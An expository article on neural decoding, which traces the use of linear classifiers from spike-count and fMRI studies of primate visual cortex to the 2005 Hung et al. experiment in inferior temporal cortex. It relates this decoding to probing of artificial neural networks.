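# From decoding neurons in visual cortex to probing artificial neural networks

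## Linear classifiers, neurons and artificial units

Neural decoding means predicting what an animal or a person sees or does from recordings of brain activity. Vision researchers usually use a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort recordings into classes such as "face" and "car". If the classifier can predict the class of a picture from the activity alone, the activity carries some information about the picture. Since the mid-2010s, machine-learning researchers have applied the same test to the internal activity of artificial neural networks, which they call probing. The arithmetic is nearly identical, but decoding uses measurements of a brain, while probing uses values computed by the network.

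### From spikes to a list of numbers

Neurons communicate by brief electrical pulses. At rest, the voltage across a neuron's membrane is about −70 millivolts. During a pulse, the voltage reverses toward positive values in about a millisecond and then recovers (*From End to End*). Physiologists call this pulse an action potential or, on a recording, a spike.

To record spikes, an experimenter lowers a fine electrode into the tissue and measures the voltage at its tip, where the signals of many cells mix. Software filters out the slow fluctuations, marks every deflection that rises above the noise, and groups the spikes by shape, since spikes from different cells tend to look different at the electrode. *Past, present and future of spike sorting techniques* estimates that the software can tell neurons apart within about 50 micrometres of the tip, and that beyond about 140 micrometres their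 spikes are lost in the background noise. In between, it can detect spikes but cannot tell which cell fired them. Researchers therefore distinguish between single-unit activity, which comes from one isolated neuron, and multi-unit activity, which pools the spikes of a few neighbouring neurons at one recording site.

The experimenter then counts spikes within a chosen time window. Hung, Kreiman and colleagues (2005), in *Fast Readout of Object Identity from Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex*, counted spikes from 100 to 300 milliseconds after a picture appeared, in four bins of 50 milliseconds, which gave four numbers per site for each presentation. Cadieu, Hong and colleagues (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks Rival the Representation of Primate IT Cortex*, measured each site's firing rate between 70 and 170 milliseconds, subtracted the background rate, and averaged over 47 presentations of the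 same image to get one number per site. Averaging removes much of the noise present in a single presentation, so accuracies based on these two measures are not directly comparable.

The numbers from all the sites, joined into one list, form the response vector x, which describes the activity evoked by one stimulus. With 256 sites and four bins, x has 1,024 entries. Experimenters often record the sites one after another, on different days, using the same pictures, and then combine the responses into one vector. Meyers and Kreiman (2011), in *Tutorial on Pattern Classification in Cell Recording*, call the result a pseudo-population. It preserves each neuron's response to the picture but loses any tendency of neurons to vary together from one showing to the next. Meyers and Kreiman warn that this loss can raise or lower the estimate of the available information, although they expect most conclusions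 to hold.

### The ventral stream

The most relevant recordings here come from the ventral stream, a chain of visual areas that primates depend on to recognize objects. It begins with the primary visual cortex (V1), runs through V2 and V4, and ends in the inferior temporal cortex (IT), whose neurons respond to complex objects. According to Hung and colleagues, the path from the retina to the front part of IT crosses at least eight synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes its signal to another. Eldridge and Sugase-Miyamoto (2025) note in *Neural correlates of visual learning and object representation in inferior temporal lobe* that IT receives direct input from V2 as well as V4, so the chain is not a strict relay. IT also projects to the frontal cortex and to areas involved in memory.

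In *How does the brain solve visual object recognition?*, DiCarlo, Zoccolan and Rust (2012) described recognition at a glance as a largely feedforward cascade that ends in a powerful representation in IT, but wrote that the algorithm behind it remained little understood. Researchers can train the same kind of classifier on recordings from V4 and from IT to see where in the cascade a property of the picture becomes easy to extract.

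### Activations in an artificial network

An artificial neural network also turns a picture into numbers in stages. Each unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds the products and a constant, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the unit's activation. The first layer of units takes the pixels as input, and each later layer takes the activations of earlier ones. The list of all activations in one layer for one picture is a response vector in the same sense as for neurons.

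For each of 1,960 images, Cadieu and colleagues collected one number from each of 168 multi-unit sites in IT and 4,096 numbers from the next-to-last layer of a well-known image-recognition network.

Layers can be much larger than that. One early stage of ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, produces a grid of 28 by 28 positions with 256 activations at each, or 200,704 numbers for one picture. In *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, Alain and Bengio (2016) pooled each feature map over the whole grid and trained their classifiers on the resulting 256 numbers. So x depends on the researcher's choices in a network, much as it depends on the choice of time window in a brain.

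Cortical recordings and network activations, the two sources of x, differ in noise and coverage. A trained network with fixed weights usually returns the same activations each time it processes the same picture, while a cortical neuron may fire three spikes at one showing and none at the next. A researcher can read every unit in a layer, but electrodes reach only a few hundred sites in a much larger population of neurons.

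### Weights, a sum and a sign

A linear classifier multiplies each number in the response vector by a weight, adds the products and a constant, and decides by the size of the sum:

f(x) = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The weights w determine how much each neuron or unit affects f(x), and in which direction. The constant b shifts the threshold. With two classes, the classifier chooses one if f(x) is positive and the other if it is negative.

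Suppose an experimenter records two neurons while a monkey looks at two faces and two cars, and gets these spike counts:

| Picture | Neuron 1 (x₁) | Neuron 2 (x₂) | x₁ − x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face A | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Face B | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Car A | 2 | 4 | −2 |
| Car B | 5 | 7 | −2 |

The pictures go car, face, car, face when sorted by neuron 1's spike count and face, car, face, car when sorted by neuron 2's, so no single threshold on either count separates faces from cars. Each count still carries some information, since neuron 1 averages 5.5 spikes for faces and 3.5 for cars, but the best threshold on either neuron gets one picture wrong. The difference x₁ − x₂ is 2 for every face and −2 for every car, so a linear classifier with weights 1 and −1 and a constant of 0 gets all four pictures right.

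If we plot neuron 1's count on the horizontal axis and neuron 2's on the vertical, each picture is a point, and f(x) = 0 is the diagonal line where the two counts are equal. The faces lie below the line and the cars above it. With three neurons the boundary would be a plane, and with more it is a hyperplane, the same flat surface in more dimensions. Classes are linearly separable if one such boundary can divide them, which depends on how the information is laid out in the activity. A response vector can contain information that is not explicit, meaning that a linear classifier cannot extract it.

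Meyers (2018), in *Using Decoding to Understand Neural Algorithms*, compares the weights in the formula to the strengths of the synapses onto the next neuron downstream, which also adds up weighted signals and fires if the total crosses a threshold. DiCarlo and Cox (2007) argue that an animal able to report whether an object was present must have "read-out" neurons somewhere that make this distinction. Neither point shows that the brain uses the particular weights a computer finds.

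### Training and testing

Training estimates w and b from examples, each a response vector with its correct label. Many solutions work in the two-neuron case. With weights 1 and −1, for example, any constant between −2 and 2 separates the four pictures. The support vector machine, which Hung and colleagues used for their main results, places the boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on either side. Here that gives a constant of 0.

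Real data make the choice harder. With 256 sites, four bins and ten showings of each of 77 pictures, seven of them for training, Hung and colleagues' classifier had 1,024 weights to estimate and 539 examples to do it with. A linear classifier with that much freedom can usually fit its training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Regularisation restrains it by adding a penalty for large weights. In the support vector machine, training minimises

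½‖w‖² + C Σ max(0, 1 − yᵢ f(xᵢ))

where yᵢ is +1 or −1 according to the class of example i. The first term keeps the weights small, and the second charges for every example that falls on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The number C sets the exchange rate between the two.

A good fit to the training examples proves little, so researchers report held-out accuracy, the share of correct predictions on data not used in training. A common method is cross-validation, in which they split the data into several parts, train on all but one, test on the one left out, and repeat until they have tested on every part. Meyers and Kreiman stress that information from the test data can easily leak into training. For instance, if an experimenter rescales each neuron's firing rate by its average over the whole data set, the test responses influence the classifier, and the measured accuracy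 can be too high.

The term "held-out" can also refer to different tests in brains and networks. Hung and colleagues mostly trained on 70% of the showings of each picture and tested on the remaining 30%, so the pictures were familiar to the classifier but the neural noise was new. In a network without noise, every showing of a picture produces the same activations, so the test data would duplicate the training data. The researcher has to hold out whole pictures instead, which tests whether the weights generalize to new faces and new cars. Hung and colleagues also did this in a separate analysis, and the two accuracies measure different things even within one brain.

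### What counts as better than guessing

A classifier's accuracy should be compared with chance level, the accuracy that guessing would achieve, which is 50% for two equally frequent classes. Suppose the two-neuron classifier is tested on four new responses: (9, 7) and (3, 2) to faces, and (4, 6) and (6, 5) to cars. It classifies the first three correctly but labels the last car a face, so its accuracy is 75%. Random guessing would get at least three of the four right in 5 cases out of 16, or 31% of the time, so this result is only weak evidence that the classifier performs above chance.

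The nominal chance level can also mislead when groups differ in size. Hung and colleagues sorted their 77 pictures into eight groups and gave chance as 12.5%. Since 77 does not divide by eight, the groups must differ in size, and a classifier that always chose the largest would score at least 13% on the full set. The difference is trivial here, but in a set with nine faces for every car, the same strategy would score 90%.

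Two checks are better safeguards than the nominal chance level. One is to run the whole analysis on activity from before the picture appeared, as Hung and colleagues did. Accuracy should then be at chance, and a higher score points to a mistake in the design or the analysis. The other is to rerun the analysis many times with the labels shuffled, which removes any link between activity and picture. In Meyers and Kreiman's example of 1,000 shuffles, significance at the 1% level requires that fewer than ten score higher than the true labels.

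### More than two classes

The sign of one sum can separate only two classes. To distinguish more than two, Hung and colleagues used the one-versus-all method, which trains one linear classifier for each class against all the others. Eight groups needed eight classifiers, and identifying the individual picture needed 77. Each classifier computes a sum for a new response, and the prediction is the class with the largest sum. If the face classifier returns 0.4, the toy classifier 0.9 and the car classifier −1.1, the answer is "toy", even though the face classifier's sum is also positive.

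Alain and Bengio wrote the multi-class version as softmax(Wh + b), where h is a layer's response vector and W has one row of weights per class. The softmax function converts the sums into probabilities that add up to one and keeps their order, so the class with the largest sum is still chosen. Training differs in that it fits all the rows together instead of one class at a time.

### Decoders and encoders

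All of these classifiers are decoders, models trained to predict a property of the stimulus from activity. Neuroscientists also call a decoder a "readout". A probe is a decoder trained on the activations of an artificial network whose weights stay unchanged. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) compare the methods of neuroscience with those of research on artificial networks, and treat "decoder" and "probe" as names for the same technique.

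An encoder works in the opposite direction and predicts activity from properties of the stimulus. Let c be +1 for a face and −1 for a car, and let s be a second property, say brightness, with a value of 3 for the A pictures and 6 for the B pictures. A simple encoder for the two neurons, x₁ = s + c and x₂ = s − c, then reproduces every count in the table. The decoder works because subtracting x₂ from x₁ cancels brightness and leaves 2c. The sum x₁ + x₂ is 2s, so a second decoder with different weights could read brightness from the same response vectors.

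He and colleagues point out that machine learning has an older use for the words "encoder" and "decoder". In that use, an encoder is often the part of a network that turns an input into an internal code, and a decoder is the part that turns the code into an output. Both are parts of the system under study, whereas a neuroscientist's decoder is a tool the researcher adds from outside.

Hung and colleagues classified neural responses x by the sign of w·x + b in 2005, and Alain and Bengio classified a network's hidden activations h with the softmax of Wh + b in 2016. Did decoding in visual cortex lead to probing, or did the two fields separately adopt the same standard tool from statistics? And does a classifier's success support the same conclusions about a network as about a cortex?

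## How neuroscientists came to decode populations of neurons

For decades before they trained classifiers on recordings from visual cortex, physiologists usually asked what a given cell responds to. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel set the pattern with studies of the cat in 1962 and the monkey in 1968. They placed an electrode beside one neuron in primary visual cortex, moved bars and edges across a screen until the neuron fired, and then varied the stimulus. Many cells fired strongly to an edge at one orientation and much less at others. A plot of a cell's firing rate against orientation is called its tuning curve, and the peak marks the cell's preferred orientation.

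The same method is harder to apply in inferior temporal cortex (IT), because nobody knows in advance which property of an object to vary. It still produced many findings, and Booth and Rolls (1998) list studies of IT neurons that respond to complex features, to parts or particular views of objects, and to bodies, faces and hands.

A tuning curve is a small encoder, since it predicts a neuron's response from a stimulus. The rest of the brain has to do the opposite and infer the stimulus from the spikes it receives. One neuron isn't enough for this. A cell that prefers vertical edges might fire ten spikes to a faint vertical edge and ten to a bright tilted one, and only cells with other preferences can resolve the ambiguity. Neuroscientists can therefore also use the same recordings to ask what the recorded cells alone reveal about the stimulus.

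### One neuron against the whole animal

In the late 1980s William Newsome, Kenneth Britten and colleagues studied a version of that question in single neurons in the middle temporal area (MT), where most cells prefer a particular direction of motion. Monkeys watched a patch of moving dots and reported which of two opposite directions the motion took. Only some of the dots moved together while the rest flickered at random, and the experimenters made the task harder by lowering that share. They recorded from an MT neuron during the same trials and matched the dots to its preferred direction and speed.

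To compare the neuron with the monkey, they had to convert spike counts into a percentage of correct answers. They imagined an observer who sees the spike counts of the recorded neuron and a partner with the opposite preference, and chooses the preferred direction of whichever fired more. The observer's accuracy is the probability that the recorded neuron's count on a trial in its preferred direction exceeds its count on a trial in the opposite direction. Suppose the neuron fired 8, 10 and 13 spikes on three trials in its preferred direction, and 5, 7 and 9 on three in the opposite direction. The preferred-direction count is higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all except 8 against 9), so the observer would be right 89% of the time. Repeating the calculation at each level of difficulty gives a performance curve for the neuron that can be compared with the monkey's.

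Most MT neurons were about as sensitive as the monkey, or more so. This is surprising because the monkey has many such neurons and could average out their noise, which should make it more sensitive than any one of them. The usual explanation is that neighbouring neurons share some of their noise, which averaging doesn't remove, and that the monkey also uses neurons poorly suited to the task. Measuring shared noise requires recording from more than one neuron at a time.

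The MT comparison introduced a decoder and measured its performance. But the decoder used only the responses of one neuron and a hypothetical partner, chose between two alternatives, and had no parameters to fit.

### The population vector

Meanwhile, physiologists studying the motor cortex, which helps to control movement, were combining the activity of many cells. Georgopoulos, Kettner and Schwartz (1988), in *Primate motor cortex and free arm movements to visual targets*, described how 475 cells could together determine the direction of a reach. The same laboratory had published a version of this work with 224 cells in 1986. In that experiment, monkeys pressed a lit button in front of them and then reached for one of eight others, each 12.5 centimetres away in a different direction.

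The cells were broadly tuned. For most of them, the firing rate d during a movement in direction M followed a cosine:

d(M) = b + k cos θ

Here θ is the angle between the movement and the cell's preferred direction, b is the cell's middle rate, and k is the depth of its tuning. For one cell, b and k were both about 17 impulses per second. The cell fired at nearly 35 impulses per second when the monkey reached in its preferred direction and almost stopped firing when the monkey reached the opposite way. A rate of 17 would fit any reach at right angles to the preferred direction, and those directions form a full circle.

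The population vector P resolves the ambiguity by a kind of vote:

P(M) = Σ (dᵢ(M) − bᵢ) Cᵢ

Cᵢ is a vector of length one in the preferred direction of cell i. Each cell contributes a vector in that direction when it fires above its middle rate, and in the opposite direction when it fires below it. The sum of the contributions from all 224 cells pointed close to the direction in which the arm moved. In related experiments, the summed vector already pointed in the direction of the coming reach while the monkey was still waiting for the signal to move.

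The population vector P is a weighted sum of firing rates, like the sum inside a linear classifier, but its weights are set differently. Each cell's weight is its preferred direction, found by regression on that cell alone, and no later step corrects the weights if the sum is wrong. This works well when the preferred directions cover the space evenly. Suppose instead that there are three equally strong cells in a plane, two preferring rightward movement and one preferring upward movement. For a reach at 45 degrees, all three contribute equally, so the sum is twice as large in the rightward direction as in the upward direction, and the population vector points at about 27 degrees. A decoder trained on example reaches could learn to halve the weight of each rightward cell, which would give the correct 45 degrees. Training can also find weights that cancel noise the cells share.

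The formula also needs a preferred direction for every cell, so it works only for things that have a direction in some space. Reaches and moving dots do, but nobody had comparable coordinates for shoes and faces. A classifier doesn't need coordinates, only a label for each response.

### Decoders in inferior temporal cortex before 2005

By 1991, Eskandar, Richmond and colleagues had trained decoders for IT. In *Decoding of Neuronal Signals in Visual Pattern Recognition*, they recorded from monkeys that were matching patterns, and trained simple artificial neural networks to distinguish the stimulus conditions using the recorded signals. They concluded that IT neurons convey information about remembered patterns as well as the current one. They also trained networks to predict the course of a neuron's response from the pattern on the screen. The paper appeared in the proceedings of a machine-learning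 conference, so decoding from visual cortex was in that field's literature early on, though later researchers may not have taken it up.

Gochin and colleagues (1994), in *Neural Ensemble Coding in Inferior Temporal Cortex*, asked how much information a group of neurons conveys. They recorded neurons one after another, 58 in one macaque and 41 in another, while the animals performed a task with correct and incorrect pairs drawn from five stimuli. Their decoder was a form of linear discriminant analysis, which sets its weights so that the average responses to different stimuli are far apart relative to the scatter around them.

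Gochin and colleagues gave their results in bits. A bit is the information that halves a set of equally likely possibilities, so identifying one of five stimuli takes log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. A single neuron conveyed 0.26 bits on average, and about 50 neurons together conveyed less than 1.9. This was far less than 50 times 0.26, or 13 bits, so they concluded that the neurons were considerably redundant. But some of the shortfall was unavoidable, because no population could have conveyed more than 2.3 bits about five stimuli, however varied its neurons.

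Their other findings support reading the stimulus from the pattern across cells. On average, a stimulus made 43% of the neurons more active, but the cells differed in how strongly they responded to each stimulus, so the relative sizes of many responses seemed to identify it. To check what they lost by recording neurons separately, Gochin and colleagues recorded up to eight at once in a third monkey. They found that shared variation carried little information about the stimulus at a time scale of 100 milliseconds. This supports combining separate recordings into one vector, although eight neurons is a small sample.

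Abbott, Rolls and Tovee (1996), in *Representational Capacity of Face Coding in Monkeys*, reached a higher estimate for neurons in the superior temporal sulcus, a groove in the temporal lobe where many cells respond to faces. Using recordings supplemented by simulation, they found that information grew in proportion to the number of neurons, and that the number of stimuli the population could encode grew exponentially. The second result follows from the first, because each additional bit doubles the number of stimuli that can be distinguished. If every neuron added a quarter of a bit, 40 neurons would carry 10 bits, enough in principle to distinguish 1,024 faces, and 80 neurons would carry 20 bits, enough for about a million.

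The growth can't stay linear forever with a fixed set of pictures, and the size of the set probably accounts for part of the disagreement with Gochin and colleagues. Rolls, Treves and Tovee (1997), in *The representational capacity of the distributed encoding of information*, recorded 14 neurons with 20 stimuli and judged their data consistent with minimal redundancy when the stimulus set is large and diverse enough. If so, they noted, a downstream neuron that received input from a random few hundred of these cells could pick up a great deal of what the whole population encodes. The evidence for this was thin, since they were extrapolating from 14 cells to hundreds.

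### A voxel is not a neuron

Researchers can rarely put electrodes in people's brains, so many use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which measures changes in the oxygen content of blood. Active neurons affect the local blood supply, so the signal is an indirect and delayed sign of neural activity. The scanner divides the brain into a grid of small blocks called voxels and returns a number for each one every second or so. *Learning to Decode Cognitive States from Brain Images* (2004) gives the typical volume of a voxel as a few tens of cubic millimetres.

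*Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* cites an estimate that one voxel of visual cortex, about three millimetres across, contains roughly 40,000 neurons. The voxel's value can stay the same while some of those neurons fire more and others less. Blood vessels are also unevenly distributed, and the blood response spreads several millimetres beyond the active neurons. So although a vector of voxel responses has the same form as a vector of neuron responses, nobody can use a voxel's weight to work out weights for the neurons inside it.

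Before they used classifiers, researchers usually mapped activation. They tested each voxel separately for a stronger response to, say, faces than to houses, and averaged over the voxels that passed. Norman, Polyn and colleagues (2006) point out in *Beyond mind-reading* that this discards signal in two ways. Voxels that respond too weakly to pass the test may still carry some information, and averaging blurs any fine pattern among those that pass. If one voxel responds with 3 to shoes and 1 to bottles, and its neighbour with 1 to shoes and 3 to bottles, the average is 2 for both objects and the difference disappears. A classifier that subtracts one voxel's response from the other's can still tell shoes from bottles.

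Norman and colleagues call the alternative multi-voxel pattern analysis. The broader term, multivariate pattern analysis, also covers data from other kinds of sensor. In steps familiar to electrophysiologists, the researcher selects voxels, assembles their values into labelled patterns, trains a classifier on some of them, and tests it on the rest.

### Object categories in the human brain

*Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex* (Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues, 2001) used a simple classifier with no fitted weights. Six people in a scanner viewed faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and scrambled pictures. Each of twelve runs contained one 24-second block per category. The researchers split the runs into odd and even and computed one pattern per category from each half, so every pattern summarised more than two minutes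 of viewing.

Then they compared the halves. They counted an identification as correct if, for example, the chair pattern from the even runs correlated better with the chair pattern from the odd runs than with the shoe pattern. The method was right in 96% of comparisons between two categories, where guessing would be right 50% of the time. When the matching category had to correlate better than all seven others, the method was right 83% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing. The patterns covered an average of 22.9 cubic centimetres of cortex per person, or several hundred voxels at the scan's resolution.

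Earlier studies had found areas that respond most to faces or to places, and some researchers took these for specialised modules. Haxby and colleagues tested whether the rest of the pattern mattered by leaving parts of it out:

| Cortex used | Volume (cm³) | Pairwise accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All object-selective ventral temporal cortex | 22.9 | 96% |
| The same, without voxels that responded most to either category compared | 15.4 | 94% |
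| Only voxels that responded most to houses | 9.6 | 93% |
| Only voxels that responded most to small objects | 6.9 | 94% |
| Only voxels that responded most to faces | 3.1 | 83% |
| Only voxels that responded most to cats | 2.6 | 85% |

Removing the strongest responses made almost no difference, which a map of peaks could not have shown. The lower scores in the last two rows are hard to interpret because those regions are also the smallest.

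Haxby and colleagues kept only the voxels whose responses differed by category. They seem to have selected these voxels using all the data, including the half they later used for comparison. This is a weakness, but the significance threshold was one in a million, so few voxels can have passed by chance, and the effect on accuracy is probably small.

High accuracy did not show what the patterns represented. Shoes look more like other shoes than like houses, so a region that responded only to shape could still produce a distinct pattern for each category. Haxby and colleagues went back to an earlier data set with photographs and line drawings of faces, houses and chairs, and compared the patterns for photographs with those for drawings. Pairwise accuracy was again 96%, which rules out brightness and contrast as the explanation but not outline. *Partially Distributed Representations of Objects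 and Faces in Ventral Temporal Cortex* later compared two classifiers of identical design, one trained on brain maps and one on a description of the images. The two tended to confuse the same categories, so visual resemblance probably accounts for a good part of the patterns.

Cox and Savoy (2003), in *Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) "brain reading"*, introduced classifiers that learn their weights. They trained linear discriminant analysis and support vector machines on voxels from predefined regions, separately for each person, to classify objects into ten categories from only 20 seconds of data. Accuracy was well above the 10% expected from guessing, even when they restricted the voxels to higher, object-selective areas, and it was just as good on data from a session more than a week later. Accuracy was highest when the voxels included lower visual areas, which respond to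 edges and their positions, so a classifier could score well without relying on an abstract representation of category.

### Orientation from voxels that barely prefer one

*Decoding the visual and subjective contents of the human brain* (Kamitani and Tong, 2005) returned to edge orientation, the property Hubel and Wiesel had studied, which fMRI seemed too coarse to detect. Cells with the same preferred orientation form columns in the cortex, which in monkeys are only 0.3 to 0.5 millimetres wide, so a voxel three millimetres across should mix all orientations about equally. Kamitani and Tong guessed that the mixture would be slightly uneven, giving each voxel a weak bias, and that a classifier could add up many of these biases to identify the orientation.

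Kamitani and Tong showed four people striped patterns at eight orientations, 22.5 degrees apart, in 16-second blocks. For each pair of orientations, they trained a linear support vector machine on 400 voxels from V1 and V2. They then combined the results into one weighted sum per orientation and predicted the orientation with the largest sum. They tested each run of the experiment with a classifier trained on the other runs.

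They reported the typical size of the error (the root mean square) instead of the percentage correct, because an answer near the right orientation is better than a distant one. The error was 17.9, 21.0, 22.2 and 31.2 degrees for the four people, compared with 52.8 for random guessing among the eight orientations. Single voxels were poorly selective, so nearly all of this precision came from combining them. For two of the participants, a classifier trained on one day's data did almost as well on data recorded 31 or 40 days later.

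The error in decoding orientation grew along the visual pathway, from about 30 degrees in V1 and V2 to 46 degrees in V4. Accuracy depended on the property being decoded as well as the area, so an area whose activity predicts orientation poorly may still predict objects well.

In a second experiment, Kamitani and Tong trained the classifier on responses to single patterns tilted to 45 or 135 degrees, then showed participants the two patterns superimposed and asked them to attend to one. Using 800 voxels from V1 to V4, the classifier identified the attended orientation nearly 80% of the time, against 50% by chance. The image was the same whichever orientation participants attended to, so the classifier must have used a difference in brain activity. Researchers have since disputed whether orientation columns cause the voxels' biases, but the accuracies do not depend on the answer.

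### The gap in 2005

By the spring of 2005, imaging studies were using trained classifiers with hundreds of measurements per picture, but each measurement averaged over tens of thousands of cells. Studies of IT recorded from individual neurons, but only a few dozen at a time and with between five and twenty stimuli. Pooling cells was also unusual. Three years later, Meyers, Freedman and colleagues (2008) wrote in *Dynamic population coding of category information in inferior temporal and prefrontal cortex* that most electrophysiology studies still analysed each neuron separately.

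Neither group of studies had tested generalisation thoroughly. Kriegeskorte and Douglas (2019), in *Interpreting encoding and decoding models*, explain why this matters using a classifier that distinguishes one picture of a cat from one picture of a dog. It would succeed on recordings from the retina, since any two different pictures produce different activity there. Adding more pictures doesn't help if the same ones appear in training and testing, so the test has to use new cats and dogs.

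Physiologists already had evidence from single cells that responses to objects in parts of temporal cortex are relatively tolerant of changes in position and size. But a cell can keep its preference for faces over cars while its firing rate drops for smaller pictures. If many cells do this to different degrees, a classifier's boundary fitted at one size may be in the wrong place for another. Only a test on the population can show whether the same weights still work. Later in 2005, Hung and colleagues were the first to train a classifier on a large sample of neurons in high-level visual cortex and then test it with the objects moved or resized.

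## The 2005 experiment on monkey inferior temporal cortex

Chou Hung, Gabriel Kreiman, Tomaso Poggio and James DiCarlo ran the experiment at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and published it in *Science* in November 2005. They had described it at greater length that July in a laboratory memo, *Ultra-fast Object Recognition from Few Spikes* (Hung, Kreiman and colleagues, 2005). They wanted to know how many IT neurons it takes to recognise an object, how quickly those neurons provide the information, and whether a decoder still works when the object moves or changes size.

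### The recordings

Two macaques earned a reward for keeping their eyes on a point in the middle of a screen. They did not have to do anything with the pictures that appeared there. Each picture stayed on for 93 milliseconds, followed by a blank screen for another 93, with up to twenty pictures in a row. Hung and colleagues chose this pace to approximate how often an animal takes in new images when it looks around freely.

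The 77 grey-scale pictures belonged to eight predefined groups: toys, foods, human faces, monkey faces, hands and other body parts, vehicles, white boxes, and computer-generated cats and dogs. The monkeys saw the whole set repeatedly, in a new random order each time, until every picture had appeared at least ten times.

Throughout, an electrode recorded multi-unit activity at one site in the front part of IT. The researchers then moved the electrode and repeated the procedure, eventually recording from 364 sites across an area of about 10 by 10 millimetres. They also used software to isolate 190 single neurons from the recordings. For each analysis, they trained and tested the classifiers on a random selection of sites and repeated this with at least 20 random selections, so the averages describe a typical selection rather than the best sites.

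The rest of the procedure is as described earlier. It uses four spike counts per site, one linear support vector machine per class, and a test on stimulus presentations not used in training.

### Many sites, each with a little information

Accuracy was high for both category and identity, and it rose with the number of sites:

| Number of sites | Category (chance 12.5%) | Identity (chance 1.3%) |
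|---|---|---|
| 100 | 81% | 49% |
| 128 | 86% | 58% |
| 256 | 94% | 72% |

The values for 100 sites are interpolated, and those for 128 come from the memo. Scores are lower for identity, but that task is harder because the classifier has to choose among 77 answers instead of eight. With 256 sites, it identified the correct answer in the identity task about 55 times as often as random guessing would.

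Accuracy grew roughly with the logarithm of the number of sites, so each doubling added a similar amount. Hung and colleagues took this as evidence against "grandmother cells", hypothetical neurons that each respond to a single object. Almost any random sample of 256 sites did well, which is what one would expect if each object affects many neurons and each neuron responds to many objects. If IT instead relied on a few grandmother cells for each toy or face, a sample of that size would miss nearly all of them, and the classifier would have to guess on most pictures. Adding a site would help only if it contained the right cell. Some very selective cells could still exist, because a small random sample would miss them.

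Accuracy with 64 isolated neurons was about the same as with 64 multi-unit sites, which suggests that the spread did not come from pooling several neurons at each multi-unit site. According to the memo, the pooled sites had about three times as many spikes but the single neurons were more sharply tuned, and these two effects cancelled out.

The researchers also trained the classifier on 256 sites and then deleted some of them before the test to imitate neuron death. Accuracy held up well, as it did when they deleted a large share of the spikes. When they picked the most informative sites instead of drawing at random, they needed far fewer, but according to Hung and colleagues the result was less robust to losses.

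### Moving and resizing the objects

To recognise objects, a visual system must respond differently to different objects (selectivity) and similarly to the same object when its image changes (invariance). Either property is easy to achieve without the other. V1 is selective, since almost any two pictures evoke different patterns of activity there, but the pattern for a shoe changes completely when the shoe moves. A neuron that fired at the same rate to everything would be perfectly invariant but couldn't distinguish one object from another.

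To test for both, Hung and colleagues recorded from 71 further sites and showed each object in five versions. One was the standard picture, 3.4 degrees of visual angle across and at the centre of gaze. Two others were half and double that size, and the last two were shifted sideways by 2 and 4 degrees. The 4-degree shift is more demanding because it moves the object entirely outside the area it originally occupied. They trained the classifier on one version of all 77 objects, then tested it on the other four versions with the same weights.

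With 64 sites, accuracy for category fell by less than 10% compared with training and testing on the same version. Identification also generalized across versions. The earlier population studies lacked this test, and its results make it hard to attribute the decoder's success to image differences unrelated to the objects.

The 2005 experiment tested only two kinds of change, in size and position. *A Balanced Comparison of Object Invariances in Monkey IT Neurons* later compared four kinds in single neurons and reported that, when the changes were large, invariance to size and position was stronger early in the response than invariance to rotation and viewpoint. The accuracy of a decoder trained on the front of a car may therefore fall by more than 10% when the car turns.

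The neurons might also have learned the invariance object by object, because the monkeys had seen each object about 30,000 times in its standard version and about 500 times in each of the others. To check this, Hung and colleagues tested each of 19 sites with ten objects the animals had never seen. They couldn't pool the sites, because every session needed a new set of objects. Instead, they ranked each site's responses to its ten objects in every version and correlated the rankings, so identical rankings would score 1. The 13 sites that distinguished between the new objects averaged 0.51 for those objects and 0.46 for familiar ones, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

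So this degree of invariance doesn't seem to require practice with the particular object, although 13 sites is a small sample. The memo's abstract went further and attributed the invariance to the "intrinsic circuitry" of the visual system. The supplement to the *Science* paper leaves open whether the invariance is innate or comes from a lifetime of looking at other objects.

Hung and colleagues did not run the same test on recordings from V1. Their evidence that V1 would not show the same invariance came from a computer model of the ventral stream, in which units near the top had the invariance but the units representing V1 cells did not.

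### How one population can give both identity and position

Hung and colleagues trained new classifiers to report which of three positions, or which of three sizes, an object had, whatever the object was. They could read both position and size from the same population of 64 sites, though three options allow only a coarse test. This result went against a common assumption that IT neurons, which are part of the ventral stream (often called the "what" pathway), achieve invariance by discarding position.

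This may look like a contradiction. How can the neurons be invariant to position and also reveal it? Consider two invented neurons whose firing drops when an object moves away from the centre of gaze:

| Object | Neuron 1 (x₁) | Neuron 2 (x₂) | x₁ − x₂ | x₁ + x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Face, centre | 20 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| Car, centre | 10 | 20 | −10 | 30 |
| Face, shifted | 12 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Car, shifted | 6 | 12 | −6 | 18 |

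Neither neuron is strictly invariant, because both lose 40% of their response after the shift. But neuron 1 still fires more to the face and neuron 2 more to the car, so the sign of the difference between their responses still identifies the object. The sum of their responses gives the position. If the neurons had swapped preferences in the shifted position, the difference would have the wrong sign and the trained weights would give the wrong answer.

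Li, Cox and colleagues (2009), in *What Response Properties Do Individual Neurons Need to Underlie Position and Clutter "Invariant" Object Recognition?*, tested this explanation. They recorded 68 IT neurons while monkeys viewed a star, a triangle and a cross at three heights, alone or together. IT neurons averaged above 0.6 on an index of how well a neuron keeps its order of preference among objects, while simulated V1 units averaged close to 0. Li and colleagues then built artificial populations with many kinds of tuning. Classifiers could identify the object well regardless of position when the neurons kept their order of preference, even if response strength varied a great deal. Constant response strength helped little, and it made position harder to recover. The classifiers were trained on every position, however, so this work explains which populations suit a linear decoder but doesn't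 repeat the test of transfer to a new position.

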